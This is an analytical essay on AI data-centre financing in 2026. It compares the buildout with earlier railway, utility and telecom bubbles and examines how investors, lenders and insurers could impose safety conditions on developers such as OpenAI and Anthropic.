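A shortage of computing might affect users before it affects research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an invented example of a developer that uses 64% of its computing to make its AI more capable and 19% to serve customers. If the developer lost a quarter of its computing, it could protect that research only by cutting everything else from 36% of the original total to 11%. It would probably have to raise prices, limit use or offer customers smaller models. But developers also use revenue from customers to persuade investors to pay for more computing, so a developer short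 of money might cut research first.

Better chips would make it easier to keep serving users. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. But agents often use a model many times to finish one task, so demand could grow even faster.

Less enthusiasm among investors would probably do most to reduce the number of companies competing at the frontier. Smaller developers cannot easily build their own data centers, and the neoclouds they might rent from have the most trouble borrowing. iNews24 reports that some industry executives expect the number of neoclouds to fall from hundreds to between seven and ten. Even a large contract may not protect a neocloud. Anthropic might be able to cancel its $45 billion agreement with Nscale if Nscale cannot finance its West Virginia site or misses the deadline.

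Better algorithms would help a smaller developer catch up only if its rivals could not use them too. Epoch AI points out that if the same idea helps everyone equally, a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power still has a tenth of its effective computing power. If investors lost faith in AI, smaller developers could therefore have to stop competing well before the leader slowed much.

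## What earlier investment bubbles show

AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026 while companies were still building data centers. Three earlier booms show how long construction can outlast investors' enthusiasm: British railways in the 1840s, American electric utilities in the 1920s, and telephone and internet networks around 2000. In all three, investors were right that the technology would change the economy, but many lost most of their money.

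### Britain's railway mania

According to Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010), British railway investment peaked in 1847 at £43.9 million, or 7.3% of national income. That was more than twice what the country spent on its military. The $777 billion that hyperscalers will probably spend in 2026 is about 2.4% of US national income, although some of it pays for sites abroad. Ahamed (2026), who wrote a history of the American railroad boom of the 1870s, estimates that spending in that boom was 2% to 3% of national income and says the resemblance frightens him.

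Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway when the Railway Mania began. In *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania*, Odlyzko (2012) recounts that supporters and opponents mostly agreed the country would need 20,000 to 30,000 miles and argued only about how fast to build them. The network did not reach 20,000 miles until around 1920.

Investors in the 1840s had a reason to ignore warnings about railway shares, because the skeptics of the 1830s had been wrong. Railway shares had also crashed in the 1830s, but people who kept them through that crash earned more than they would have on government bonds.

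Individuals supplied almost all the money. They put down a small deposit, such as £1 on a £20 share, and agreed to pay the rest when the company called for it. If good news made the full share worth £21, the £1 deposit was worth £2, so people could make large profits on small sums. But they still owed the rest, and companies kept demanding it after share prices fell.

Railway companies promised that new lines would cost about £20,000 a mile and bring in £2,000 a mile each year. Odlyzko (2012) found in *The Railway Mania* that they usually cost £30,000 to £40,000 and brought in £1,000 to £1,500. Yearly revenue, before operating costs, was therefore about 2.5% to 5% of the construction cost instead of the promised 10%. An index of railway shares fell 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849.

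Campbell and Turner, in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, found very few gullible amateurs in the investor records. Railway insiders invested substantial amounts of their own money and did no better than other experienced investors. So when investors risk their own money, as Son has done with SoftBank, that is good evidence that they believe in the investment, but not that they are right.

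### Insull's electricity companies

Samuel Insull built one of the largest American utility groups of the 1920s from a power company in Chicago. Electric utilities' capital spending was only about 1% of national income, but they financed that spending through layers of companies that each borrowed separately.

Suppose a power company has plants worth 100 and debts of 50, so its shares are worth 50. A holding company buys those shares and borrows half the price. A second holding company buys the first one's shares for 25 and also borrows half. The second company's owners now control plants worth 100 with 12.5 of their own money. If the plants lose an eighth of their value, those owners lose their entire investment.

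Insull believed demand for electricity would keep growing, and he was nearly right. American utilities generated about 14% less power in 1932 than in 1929, a small drop for the worst years of the Depression, and passed their old peak by 1935. But he had borrowed heavily in 1930 to buy out a rival shareholder, using shares in his own companies as collateral. Share prices kept falling until the collateral no longer covered the loans, and his main holding companies failed in April 1932, though the power companies beneath them kept supplying electricity.

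Insull's case is the closest to SoftBank's. Like Insull, SoftBank owns companies that borrow separately. It has much less debt at the parent level than Insull had, but its main holdings are riskier than power companies. An investor with this structure can be right about demand ten years ahead and still fail because of a bad year or two before then.

### The internet traffic that never came

Between 1996 and 2000, American telecom companies raced to lay fiber-optic cable. Their capital spending peaked at roughly 1% of national income. Odlyzko estimates that long-haul fiber alone cost on the order of $100 billion over several years.

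According to Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*, almost everyone in the industry believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* found that it was actually doubling about once a year. Over four years, traffic would grow about 25,000-fold at the believed rate, compared with about 16-fold at the actual rate.

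The claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days had once been roughly true. Traffic on the main US networks grew about elevenfold a year in 1995 and 1996, then only doubled each year. A message to a mailing list for network engineers traces the 100-day figure to an April 1998 paper by the US Commerce Department, which attributed it to UUNET, a large internet carrier owned by WorldCom. But UUNET's Mike O'Dell said in a May 2000 talk that the network's capacity was doubling every four months, which is eightfold a year. At the end of that year, he wrote that capacity was growing at that rate while traffic was only doubling each year.

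Even people with better data repeated the claim. In March 2000, the head of London's internet exchange said its traffic doubled about every hundred days, when its own statistics showed that doubling took more than 200. The mistake matters for AI because it is easier to count data center capacity than to measure how much of it is used.

From the end of 1997 to the end of 2001, the length of long-distance fiber in the United States grew fivefold and better equipment let each fiber carry about 100 times as much data, while demand grew about fourfold.

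Telecom companies paid for the networks with new shares, junk bonds and loans from their suppliers. Lucent, which made telephone equipment, had promised its customers about $8 billion of financing by 2000. One of them, Winstar, went bankrupt in 2001 after Lucent refused to lend it more. Lucent lost both the loan and a customer, and Nvidia's guarantees now expose it to the same risk.

Son was among the biggest losers. SoftBank had invested in hundreds of internet companies, and its shares lost well over 90% of their value after February 2000. Son's fortune shrank by about $70 billion. But SoftBank had also put $20 million into the Chinese online retailer Alibaba in 2000, and that stake was eventually worth more than $100 billion. Son may have concluded from this, as railway investors did from the 1830s, that those who hold on through a crash get their money back.

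### Whether high share prices make companies build more

Investors trade existing shares with each other, so a high share price need not affect construction. It does if companies sell new shares at that price and spend the money on building. Gilchrist, Himmelberg and Huberman (2005) studied this in *Do Stock Price Bubbles Influence Corporate Investment?*. They used the theory described earlier, in which optimists set the price because skeptics cannot sell short, though the company can still issue more shares.

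In one model, a company's managers know its shares are overpriced. They sell some but hold back enough to keep the price above its true level, just as a monopolist limits output to keep prices high. Suppose shares cost 40% more than they are worth and the company sells 14% of itself to the public. A new project that would normally have to earn 20% a year to cover wear and the cost of capital now has to earn only about 14%, or 17% if the company sells half as many shares. A huge bubble can therefore cause little extra construction if companies issue few shares.

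To test the model, Gilchrist and his coauthors measured disagreement about each company by the spread of analysts' profit forecasts, using 22,522 yearly observations of American companies from 1986 to 2000. To separate disagreement from good business prospects, they estimated what happened after it rose by more than the company's current sales relative to its capital could explain. Share prices, sales of new shares and investment all increased, as the model predicted.

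Disagreement had a small effect on investment, explaining only 1.4% of the variation in a company's investment over time, compared with about 6% of the variation in its share sales. These figures may be too low for a boom, because the method removes anything that affects all companies in the same year. They may also be too low because analysts probably disagree less than investors do.

In a 2013 study of the same period, Murillo Campello and John Graham looked at manufacturers outside the technology sector. The internet had little to do with these companies' prospects, so a rise in their share prices during the bubble was less likely to reflect better opportunities. When their share prices rose, manufacturers that had trouble raising money sold new shares and invested more, while those with easy access to money did not respond in the same way.

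That difference fits what analysts expected after the sell-off of November 2026. They cut their spending forecasts far more for neoclouds than for Microsoft or Amazon. Share prices matter most to companies that cannot build without selling shares or borrowing against them.

### Why builders underestimate one another

An industry can build too much even without a stock market bubble if each company ignores what the others are doing. Robin Greenwood and Samuel Hanson (2015) found evidence of this among owners of dry bulk ships, which carry cargo such as coal and grain. When shipping rates were high, owners paid more for used ships and ordered more new ones. Between 1976 and 2010, high earnings, high ship prices and heavy investment were all followed by poor returns.

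A ship takes a year or more to build, so owners who order during a shortage all receive their ships at about the same time. Greenwood and Hanson concluded that owners expected high demand to last too long and underestimated how many ships their rivals would order. Owners could have checked the number of ships on order, which shipping brokers publish.

*Boom and Gloom* found a similar pattern in the hotel industry. For each additional standard deviation of hotel construction in a county in a given year, hotels built there that year performed 3% to 5% worse. General credit conditions did not explain the result.

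A data center developer can make the same mistake. If customers need ten more sites and ten developers each build two, there will be ten sites too many, even though every developer was right about demand. Hyperscalers announce their spending plans, which should help, but shipowners ordered too many ships even though order figures were published. A company that expects superintelligence may also think its rivals could never build too much.

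### Whether a crash proves that investors were irrational

Share prices can rise and then collapse without investors having made a mistake. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) attributes this to a change in the kind of risk a new technology carries. At first only a few small companies use it, and an investor who holds many other shares loses little if it fails. As the technology proves successful, the whole economy becomes more likely to adopt it, and a failure would then make everyone poorer. Investors therefore demand a higher return for holding the shares, so the price falls.

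In this model, good news about productivity first raises share prices because it means higher profits. Later, such news lowers them because it brings adoption closer. The pattern looks like a bubble to historians, who choose to study the technologies that succeeded, but investors at the time could not have predicted the fall. Pástor and Veronesi found patterns consistent with this in American railroad shares before the Civil War and in internet shares. Between 1997 and 2002, the Nasdaq index's sensitivity to movements in the whole market doubled and its volatility tripled.

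In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, Gutierrez and Ready (2026) reran the model and found that the crash depends on an artificial assumption that society must decide on one fixed date whether to adopt the technology. As that date approaches, a little good news can change the expected outcome from never adopting the technology to adopting it immediately, and the risk jumps. If society can adopt the technology at any time, the risk builds up gradually and prices keep rising under the model's standard settings.

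The theory also requires prices to fall while profits are still improving. Internet companies' profits fell along with their share prices after 2000. AI companies' profits and share prices both rose from October 2022 to December 2025, even though adoption was well underway. The data end before the 2026 sell-off, but investors had more ordinary reasons to sell then, such as higher interest rates and obstacles to construction.

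Shares in the railways of the 1830s collapsed, yet the lines became profitable a few years later. A fall in AI shares would therefore not by itself show that the data centers were a mistake.

### Whether bubbles pay for useful things

Some economists think society gains from bubbles even when investors lose. Carlota Perez argued in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) that speculators pay for a new technology's infrastructure, a crash follows, and people in the rest of the economy then learn to use that infrastructure. William Janeway, a venture capitalist and economist, similarly argues that bubbles can fund experiments and networks that careful investors would not.

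One reason careful investors refuse to fund a good idea is that competitors soon copy it. *Are bubbles good, actually?* (Harford, 2025) cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovating companies in the United States kept only 3.7% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, while the rest went to everyone else. An AI data center could therefore be a bad investment and still benefit the public.

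But investors in a bubble can also fund the wrong projects. The historian William Quinn told Harford that Britain's railway network was inefficiently designed because investors, not planners, chose the routes, and that this still causes problems. Parliament approved about 8,000 miles of new railway during the mania, but companies built only about half of it.

The argument that bubbles leave behind useful infrastructure is weaker for AI chips than for railways or fiber. Trains still run on routes from the 1840s, and fiber left unused for ten years can still carry data. If demand for computing took ten years to catch up with supply, today's chips would be obsolete long before then. Only about a third of a site's cost goes to things that last longer, such as the building and power equipment.

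Developers keep the algorithms they discover and the models they train during an AI boom, and these do not wear out, although running them requires chips. Someone who thinks advanced AI is dangerous may count this as a further harm of the bubble, because a crash would not undo the progress investors had funded.

### How the AI buildout compares

| | Railways, 1840s | Utilities, 1920s | Telecom, around 2000 | AI, 2026 |
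|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending at its highest, as a share of national income | 7.3% | About 1% | About 1% | About 2.4% so far |
| Main sources of money | Individuals buying shares | Shares and layers of debt | Shares, junk bonds, supplier loans | Company cash and a growing amount of debt |
| Life of the main asset | Many decades | Decades | Decades for fiber | Perhaps three to seven years |
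| Demand | Far below forecasts | Dipped, then recovered | Far below forecasts | Above supply |
| Builders | Many companies | A few large groups | Many new companies | Mainly five hyperscalers |

Debt makes a crash more harmful because lenders' losses can spread. Quinn told Harford that a bursting bubble does limited damage when banks have stayed out of it, as they did in the 1840s. The Economist's *What if the AI bubble bursts* lists who bears the losses among the four factors that matter most. But the economist Paul Krugman points out that Britain still had a nasty recession when railway spending fell. The AI boom began more like the railway boom, funded with owners' money, but has become more like the telecom boom as borrowing has grown.

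Demand from paying customers is harder to compare. Price of Thinking, citing the journalist Derek Thompson, puts AI data center spending in 2025 at six or seven times AI revenue, compared with four times for telecom and twice for railways. The railway figure depends on the year. Odlyzko's data show that British railways spent twice their revenue in 1845 but more than five times their revenue in 1847. AI's ratio is therefore high, but not far above the railway peak. Unlike the owners of empty fiber, AI companies have customers waiting for computing capacity. But some of those customers are spending investors' money, so a loss of investor confidence could reduce demand and funding at the same time.

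Because spending is concentrated in five rich companies, a wave of bankruptcies is less likely than it was in telecom, but a few executives could cut a large part of the world's data center construction within months. If neoclouds fail, the companies that still have cash are the most likely to buy their sites. After 2002, internet companies bought unused fiber cheaply from failed networks, and a crash in AI could give the leading developers cheaper computing.

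### How long building continued after each crash

Railway share prices peaked in the summer of 1845, but spending kept rising for two years.

| Year | Railway spending | Share of national income | Miles open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | £5.0 million | 1.0% | 2,148 |
| 1845 | £13.1 million | 2.4% | 2,441 |
| 1846 | £30.0 million | 5.2% | 3,036 |
| 1847 | £43.9 million | 7.3% | 3,945 |
| 1848 | £33.1 million | 5.7% | 5,345 |
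| 1849 | £24.8 million | 4.2% | 6,032 |
| 1850 | £13.1 million | 2.5% | 6,621 |

Almost 90% of the money spent on British railways from 1844 to 1850 was spent after 1845. New projects declined much sooner than construction did. Parliament approved a record 4,538 miles of new line in 1846 but only 8 miles in 1850.

Shareholders had agreed to pay for their shares in installments, so companies did not need to find new investors for every mile. Companies also had reason to finish the lines they had started. Suppose a company has spent 30 on a line that needs another 14 to finish and will then be worth only 25. The company has lost money, but finishing the line still makes sense because it will be worth more than the 14 left to spend.

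Building stopped sooner in the other two cases. American utilities kept up their construction through 1930, partly because President Hoover asked them to, but had cut it by more than 80% by 1933. Telecom spending peaked in 2000, the year technology shares crashed, and fell by roughly half by 2003. The new telecom companies relied on continually selling bonds and shares to fund construction, so they had to stop building when investors stopped buying.

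Hyperscalers resemble the railways because they have their own income and have already signed contracts for much of their future spending. Neoclouds resemble the telecom companies because they need new loans to keep building.

But a half-finished data center is easier to abandon than a half-finished railway, because the most expensive part comes last. At Epoch AI's prices, the owner of a one-gigawatt site who has spent $14 billion on the building and its equipment still needs $30 billion of computers. If the finished site would be worth only $25 billion, the owner would lose less by leaving the building empty, unless it has already ordered the chips and cannot cancel. Spending on AI could therefore fall faster than railway spending did, even at companies with plenty of money.

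If AI shares peaked in October 2026 and hyperscalers followed the railways' timing, their spending would not peak until late 2028. Neoclouds' spending would already be near its peak if it followed the telecom pattern. In analysts' forecasts, which fall between the two, most of the lost construction comes from 2028 onward. The leading developers could therefore still expect computing power to grow rapidly for at least another year after a crash.

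## What investors and lenders can demand of AI developers

Investors and lenders can attach conditions to the money they provide AI developers, including conditions about safety. The conditions that have become public mostly concern corporate structure, revenue and repayment.

### The tools and how investors have used them

An investor has the most power before handing over the money. An investor who pays in installments keeps some of that power until the last payment. After that, an investor needs rights in a contract or in the company's charter, such as a board seat, a veto or a vote. Lenders rely on covenants. Insurers can set terms if a developer cannot borrow or sign contracts without insurance.

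| Tool | When it has force | Publicly known use at frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions before payment | Until the investor pays | To change OpenAI's corporate structure |
| Payment in stages | While the developer still needs the later payments | To reward revenue and chip deliveries at Anthropic |
| Board seats and vetoes | When the investor's director can block a decision | Commercial protection |
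| Loan covenants | When a breach costs more than compliance | To protect repayment |
| Insurance terms | When the developer cannot do business uninsured | Little sign of use for safety |
| Shareholder votes | When no founder or trust controls the outcome | To ask for reports on AI, usually without success |
| Refusal to invest | When few others would supply the money | No known case of stopping a developer |

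DeepMind's founders reportedly set an early safety condition when Google bought the company in 2014, insisting on an ethics board to oversee the technology. Google never published the board's membership, and no outsider could enforce the promise.

A few investors have chosen developers for safety reasons. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who worries that AI could cause human extinction, led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. Five years later the company raised $65 billion in one round, more than 500 times as much, so an investor of Tallinn's size now has little influence.

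Insurers could in theory reward AI developers for safety without owning shares in them. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has reason to inspect a company and charge it less if it is careful. But a policy that pays at most $1 billion costs the insurer the same whether an accident does $1 billion or $1 trillion of damage, so the insurer has no more reason to prevent the larger accident. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic warns in its listing documents that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

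### How investors helped reverse the firing of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Investors had no seats on that board and could not outvote it. OpenAI had advised them to think of their investment "in the spirit of a donation."

Microsoft, the largest investor, had other forms of power. It had promised OpenAI about $13 billion, much of it in cloud computing it was still delivering, and it had a license to OpenAI's technology. It offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many also had money at stake, because the investment firm Thrive Capital had been preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

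*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Altman returned four days after his firing and that most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review later attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety, so the crisis was not a clear case of investors overruling a safety decision. But the threat to hire away the staff would have been just as powerful if the board had acted for safety reasons.

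Few investors or lenders could offer a developer's researchers another place to train models, as Microsoft did. A pension fund or insurer that disagreed with the developer's board could withhold money, but it could not make that offer.

### What SoftBank's condition achieved in 2025

In March 2025, SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. SoftBank would provide $20 billion of the money it promised only if OpenAI changed its corporate structure by the end of the year. The existing structure capped investors' profits and gave them unusual claims instead of ordinary shares.

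OpenAI completed the change in October, and SoftBank paid the rest by the end of December. By making this payment conditional on the change, SoftBank had helped to reorganize a leading AI developer in about seven months. The condition worked because a lot of money depended on it, it had a deadline, and both sides could easily check whether it had been met.

SoftBank got less than OpenAI had first planned. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have opposed OpenAI's restructuring, and in May OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. Under the final arrangement, the nonprofit owned 26% of the business and could appoint and remove all of the business's directors.

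The main new safety power came from the attorneys general's review. Stokel-Walker reports that OpenAI's agreement with California lets the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee block a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Altman or someone he designates still ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

SoftBank could have asked for a similar power as a condition of its $20 billion. It has since paid OpenAI everything it promised, so it can no longer threaten to withhold an installment.

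### What Anthropic's listing tells shareholders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. To protect that purpose, it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before going public in November, describes five classes of shares.

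| Class | Main holders | Voting power | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | At most 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The trust | Elects most of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | No |

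According to the filing, buyers of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter." If most founders cannot agree, the votes of their special share are split the same way as the Class A votes, so public shareholders could matter. The special share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained at their company for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which would make a quick takeover by shareholders harder.

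Investors in Anthropic had more formal power before its listing. Holders of preferred shares elected one of the seven directors. Under earlier versions of the charter, some decisions needed either that director's approval or the support of 61% of the board, which meant five directors (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). Now the trust elects four directors and the founders control the election of the other three.

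The trust's power over safety is less clear. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says that the trust can stop company decisions. But Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that, according to the filing, the trust has no authority over daily management and strategy. The trust could replace directors who ignored a danger, but that would take longer than stopping a release. Kevin Frazier, a University of Texas law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring release decisions to go to the board.

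The trust's independence also has limits. The founders helped choose the first trustees, and Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He considers it a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trust's four current members have backgrounds in global health, national security, economics and physics. The board has its own safety and risk committee, whose members in October were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

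In its IPO filing, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and says that AI capabilities could advance faster than its safety measures, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. The section on risks runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the section contains little about risks to people other than investors. Disclosing a risk protects a company from later claims that it hid the risk, but doesn't oblige the company to reduce it.

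Shareholders also learn little about when Anthropic would accept a delay. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does, and that it expects to lose to rivals unless it uses AI to improve AI. Yet ten days after the share sale closed, Anthropic announced the training delay mentioned earlier. Shareholders had no say in that decision, and would have had none if the company had decided to train the model faster.

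Unhappy shareholders can still sell. A lower share price would hurt employees who own shares and make it more expensive to raise money later. Under Delaware law, shareholders who own at least 2% of a listed public benefit corporation, or $2 million of its shares if that is less, can also sue if they think directors have failed to balance its obligations. But courts give directors wide discretion, and a shareholder could also sue by arguing that Anthropic had sacrificed too much profit for safety.

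Anthropic's suppliers have stronger contracts than its public shareholders do. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, and that some of Amazon's money depends on computing capacity. Anthropic can also issue up to $42 billion of notes to the chip company Broadcom instead of paying rent on equipment. The notes normally carry 9% interest, but this rises to 13% if Anthropic issues them during a breach of the agreement, a difference of about $1.7 billion a year on the full amount. Anthropic blacked out large parts of the contracts, including the revenue targets.

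### Shareholder resolutions and large funds

Shareholders of a listed company can propose resolutions. In 2024, 37.5% of the votes at Apple supported a proposal by the AFL-CIO, a federation of labor unions, for a report on the company's use of AI. In 2025, Apple's shareholders rejected a proposal about the data used for AI, and similar proposals failed at other technology companies. These resolutions usually ask for disclosure and are not binding, so even a majority vote would not require a company to delay a dangerous model.

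Outside shareholders cannot win a vote at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, or at Alphabet, where Google's founders do. Amazon and Microsoft have no controlling founder, so a campaign backed by the largest funds could succeed there. But in November 2025, US regulators said they would stop reviewing most company decisions to leave shareholder proposals off the ballot, which makes it easier for companies to avoid a vote.

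Large investors can also publish what they expect of companies and vote against directors who ignore it. In 2023, Norway's sovereign fund published its expectation that boards understand AI, manage its risks and be open about how they use it. Since 2025, the guidelines of Glass Lewis, which advises funds on how to vote, have allowed it to recommend votes against directors, but only after poor oversight of AI has materially harmed shareholders.

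### Whether owning several rivals makes investors prefer a slower race

An investor who owns several rival developers gains less when one of them beats the others. Suppose a developer can spend 4 on hurrying out a model that takes 10 of profit from its rivals. An investor who owns 1% of that developer and nothing else gains 0.06. An investor who owns 1% of every developer in the race loses 0.04, because the 10 only moves from one of its companies to another while the 4 is gone. In general:

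investor's gain = a × (G − c) − b × G

Here, a is the investor's share of the developer that hurries, b is its average share of the rivals that lose profit, G is the profit that developer takes from them, and c is the cost of hurrying. In the example, the investor prefers a slower race if its average share of the rivals is more than 60% of its share of the developer that hurries. The risk of an accident that harmed the whole industry would lower that threshold.

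MGX seems a promising case because it owns parts of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. But those three also compete with Google, Meta and Chinese developers. If only half of the 10 came from companies MGX owned, equal 1% stakes would give it a gain of 0.01, so it would slightly prefer the race. Its stakes are also unlikely to be equal, and as the Anthropic stake grows relative to the others, MGX has more reason to want Anthropic to win.

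MGX has other reasons not to restrain the three AI developers it has invested in. It owns part of the data center operator Aligned, which can charge higher rents when developers compete for computing power. MGX also says the three developers serve different markets. If so, they take less profit from one another, and MGX gains less by restraining them.

Even an investor that wanted to slow the race would need a way to do it. MGX's unrealized gain of $20 billion on Anthropic is only a little over 1% of Anthropic's value, and Anthropic's founders control general votes. Google both competes with Anthropic and owns shares in it, so it gets back a little of any profit that Anthropic takes from it, but its shares carry no votes.

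Economists disagree about whether common ownership affects competition at all. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated in 2018 that it had raised US airline ticket prices by 3% to 7%. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone found no such effect in the same industry in 2022. They traced the earlier link with prices to airlines' market shares, which the original measure had combined with ownership.

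Common owners may reduce competition between companies without giving orders. In a 2023 paper, Miguel Antón, Florian Ederer, Mireia Giné and Schmalz found that in industries with more common ownership, executives' pay depended less on their own company's performance. Executives with less to gain from beating rivals may compete less aggressively. This seems to have little influence on AI founders, who own large stakes in their companies and often believe it matters who builds superintelligence first.

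The evidence also concerns ordinary competition, which usually benefits customers. If a common owner told rival developers to slow down together, a court might treat this as an illegal agreement to restrict supply, even if the owner's motive was safety. In November 2024, Texas and other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, accusing them of using their stakes in rival coal companies to reduce coal production, which the three asset managers denied.

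### Why very diversified owners might want more caution

A fund that owns a small part of almost every large company has more reason to oppose risky shortcuts in AI development than a fund that owns only AI shares. Suppose a shortcut would raise the value of AI shares by 3% but bring a 1% chance of an accident that cut all share prices by 40%. A fund with $100 invested entirely in AI would expect to gain $3 from the shortcut and lose $0.40 from the risk of an accident. A fund with $10 in AI and $90 in other companies would expect to gain only $0.30 and lose the same $0.40, so it should oppose the shortcut.

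This argument applies best to disasters that damage the economy but leave investors alive. For the reasons given earlier, human extinction barely affects financial calculations. Diversified owners may also gain from some of AI's harms. For example, replacing workers with cheaper AI would lower wages but might make the fund's companies more profitable.

Index fund managers have little financial reason to spend much on supervising AI companies. A fund that charges 0.05% a year earns an extra $500,000 a year for every $1 billion of losses it prevents. Competing funds that own the same shares get the same benefit without paying for the supervision.

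Diversified owners have sometimes acted anyway. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a small fund that owned about 0.02% of the oil company ExxonMobil, won three board seats with the support of BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street. The campaign combined climate concerns with complaints about poor returns, so it does not show that these funds would accept lower profits at one company to protect the rest. It also depended on ExxonMobil's shareholders having the power to elect the whole board, which Anthropic's shareholders lack.

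### When investors have enough power to insist

A developer will accept an investor's safety condition if meeting it costs less than losing the investor. Suppose a developer is raising $30 billion from one investor and would have to sell the same shares for about 5% less to anyone else. Losing the investor would cost existing owners roughly $1.5 billion, so they should be willing to accept safety measures that cost up to that amount. If the investor were supplying only $1 billion of the $30 billion, losing it would cost them about $50 million.

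The cost of delaying a model could easily fall between those figures. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, according to Mowshowitz, or about $1.3 billion a week. If a six-week delay reduced revenue by 5% during that time, the company would lose about $390 million. The large investor could ask for such a delay, but the small one could do so only if it persuaded others to join it.

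Anthropic currently has little need to accept difficult terms. It sold a record $81.3 billion of shares (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*) only two weeks after AI shares plunged. The banks running the sale then used their option to buy more, bringing the total to 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion, including money from a private sale of shares to partners, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). Google bought $10 billion of those shares and in return halved the $20 billion of conditional funding that Anthropic could still request, so Anthropic received that $10 billion without conditions.

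Anthropic would have about $250 billion, including the $131 billion that Mowshowitz says it already had. That is less than a third of its roughly $800 billion in computing commitments, so investors may regain some power if its revenue is lower than expected.

Investors have more power over OpenAI because it cannot yet sell shares to the public, its sales growth has slowed and it depends on a few backers. Nvidia has not agreed to guarantee the later phases of the Ohio campus, so lenders to those phases should be in an especially strong position. Neoclouds need money even more, but they rent out computers and don't decide how developers test their models. A lender would have to make the neocloud impose safety terms on its customers, who might then rent elsewhere.

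A safety condition also has to be measurable. Investors tie payments to revenue and chip deliveries because both sides can count them, but they could easily disagree about whether a model is "safe". Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company's progress on safety and includes comments from the trust, but a lender would want a judgment from someone Anthropic did not choose. Some of Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, which is also a vague term, so in October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration that OpenAI had built it.

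Finally, the investor must be willing to lose the deal. That is difficult for a fund like MGX, which attracts clients by offering access to developers that other investors cannot reach. It is also difficult for investors who strongly believe superintelligence is coming, because they expect to regret missing the investment more than others would. The people most likely to take the dangers of superintelligence seriously may therefore be among the least willing to walk away.

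### A loan covenant tied to an independent audit

A workable safety covenant would probably cover whether a developer followed specific procedures, since nobody can certify that a frontier model is harmless. Suppose lenders offer $20 billion for a data center in four installments of $5 billion. The covenant could work as follows:

1. Before signing, the developer and lenders agree on a list of auditors and attach a copy of the developer's safety framework to the contract, so that the developer cannot satisfy the audit by weakening the framework later.
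2. Before each installment, an auditor checks whether the developer completed the tests it had promised for every model it released or used internally, secured its models against theft, and fixed serious problems from the last audit.
3. If the developer fails, it has 90 days to correct the problem. Until the auditor is satisfied, the lenders pay no further installments, but the developer can keep using the computers it already has.
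4. The interest rate rises by one percentage point during a failure. The extra interest goes into an account that pays for repairs, so the lenders do not profit from poor safety.
5. The lenders can demand early repayment only if the developer lies to the auditor or refuses access.

Withholding the installment would matter far more than raising the interest rate. If OpenAI had already received $10 billion, one extra percentage point of interest would cost it $100 million a year, less than a day of its revenue. Some companies already have loans whose interest rate depends on meeting environmental targets, and critics say the adjustments are too small to change what the companies do.

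The borrower is often not the AI developer. At the Ohio campus, the borrower would be a company set up by SB Energy, and OpenAI would be the tenant, so OpenAI would have to agree to the audit in its lease. The lease must still require OpenAI to pay rent after a failed audit, because otherwise lenders and rating agencies would regard it as weaker security for the loan.

Lenders might not enforce the covenant, because withholding money from a half-built data center could reduce the value of their own collateral. The contract could let the auditor's decision block the next installment automatically, but lenders and borrowers can agree to change a contract. A government or foundation that supplied part of the loan could insist on a veto over such changes.

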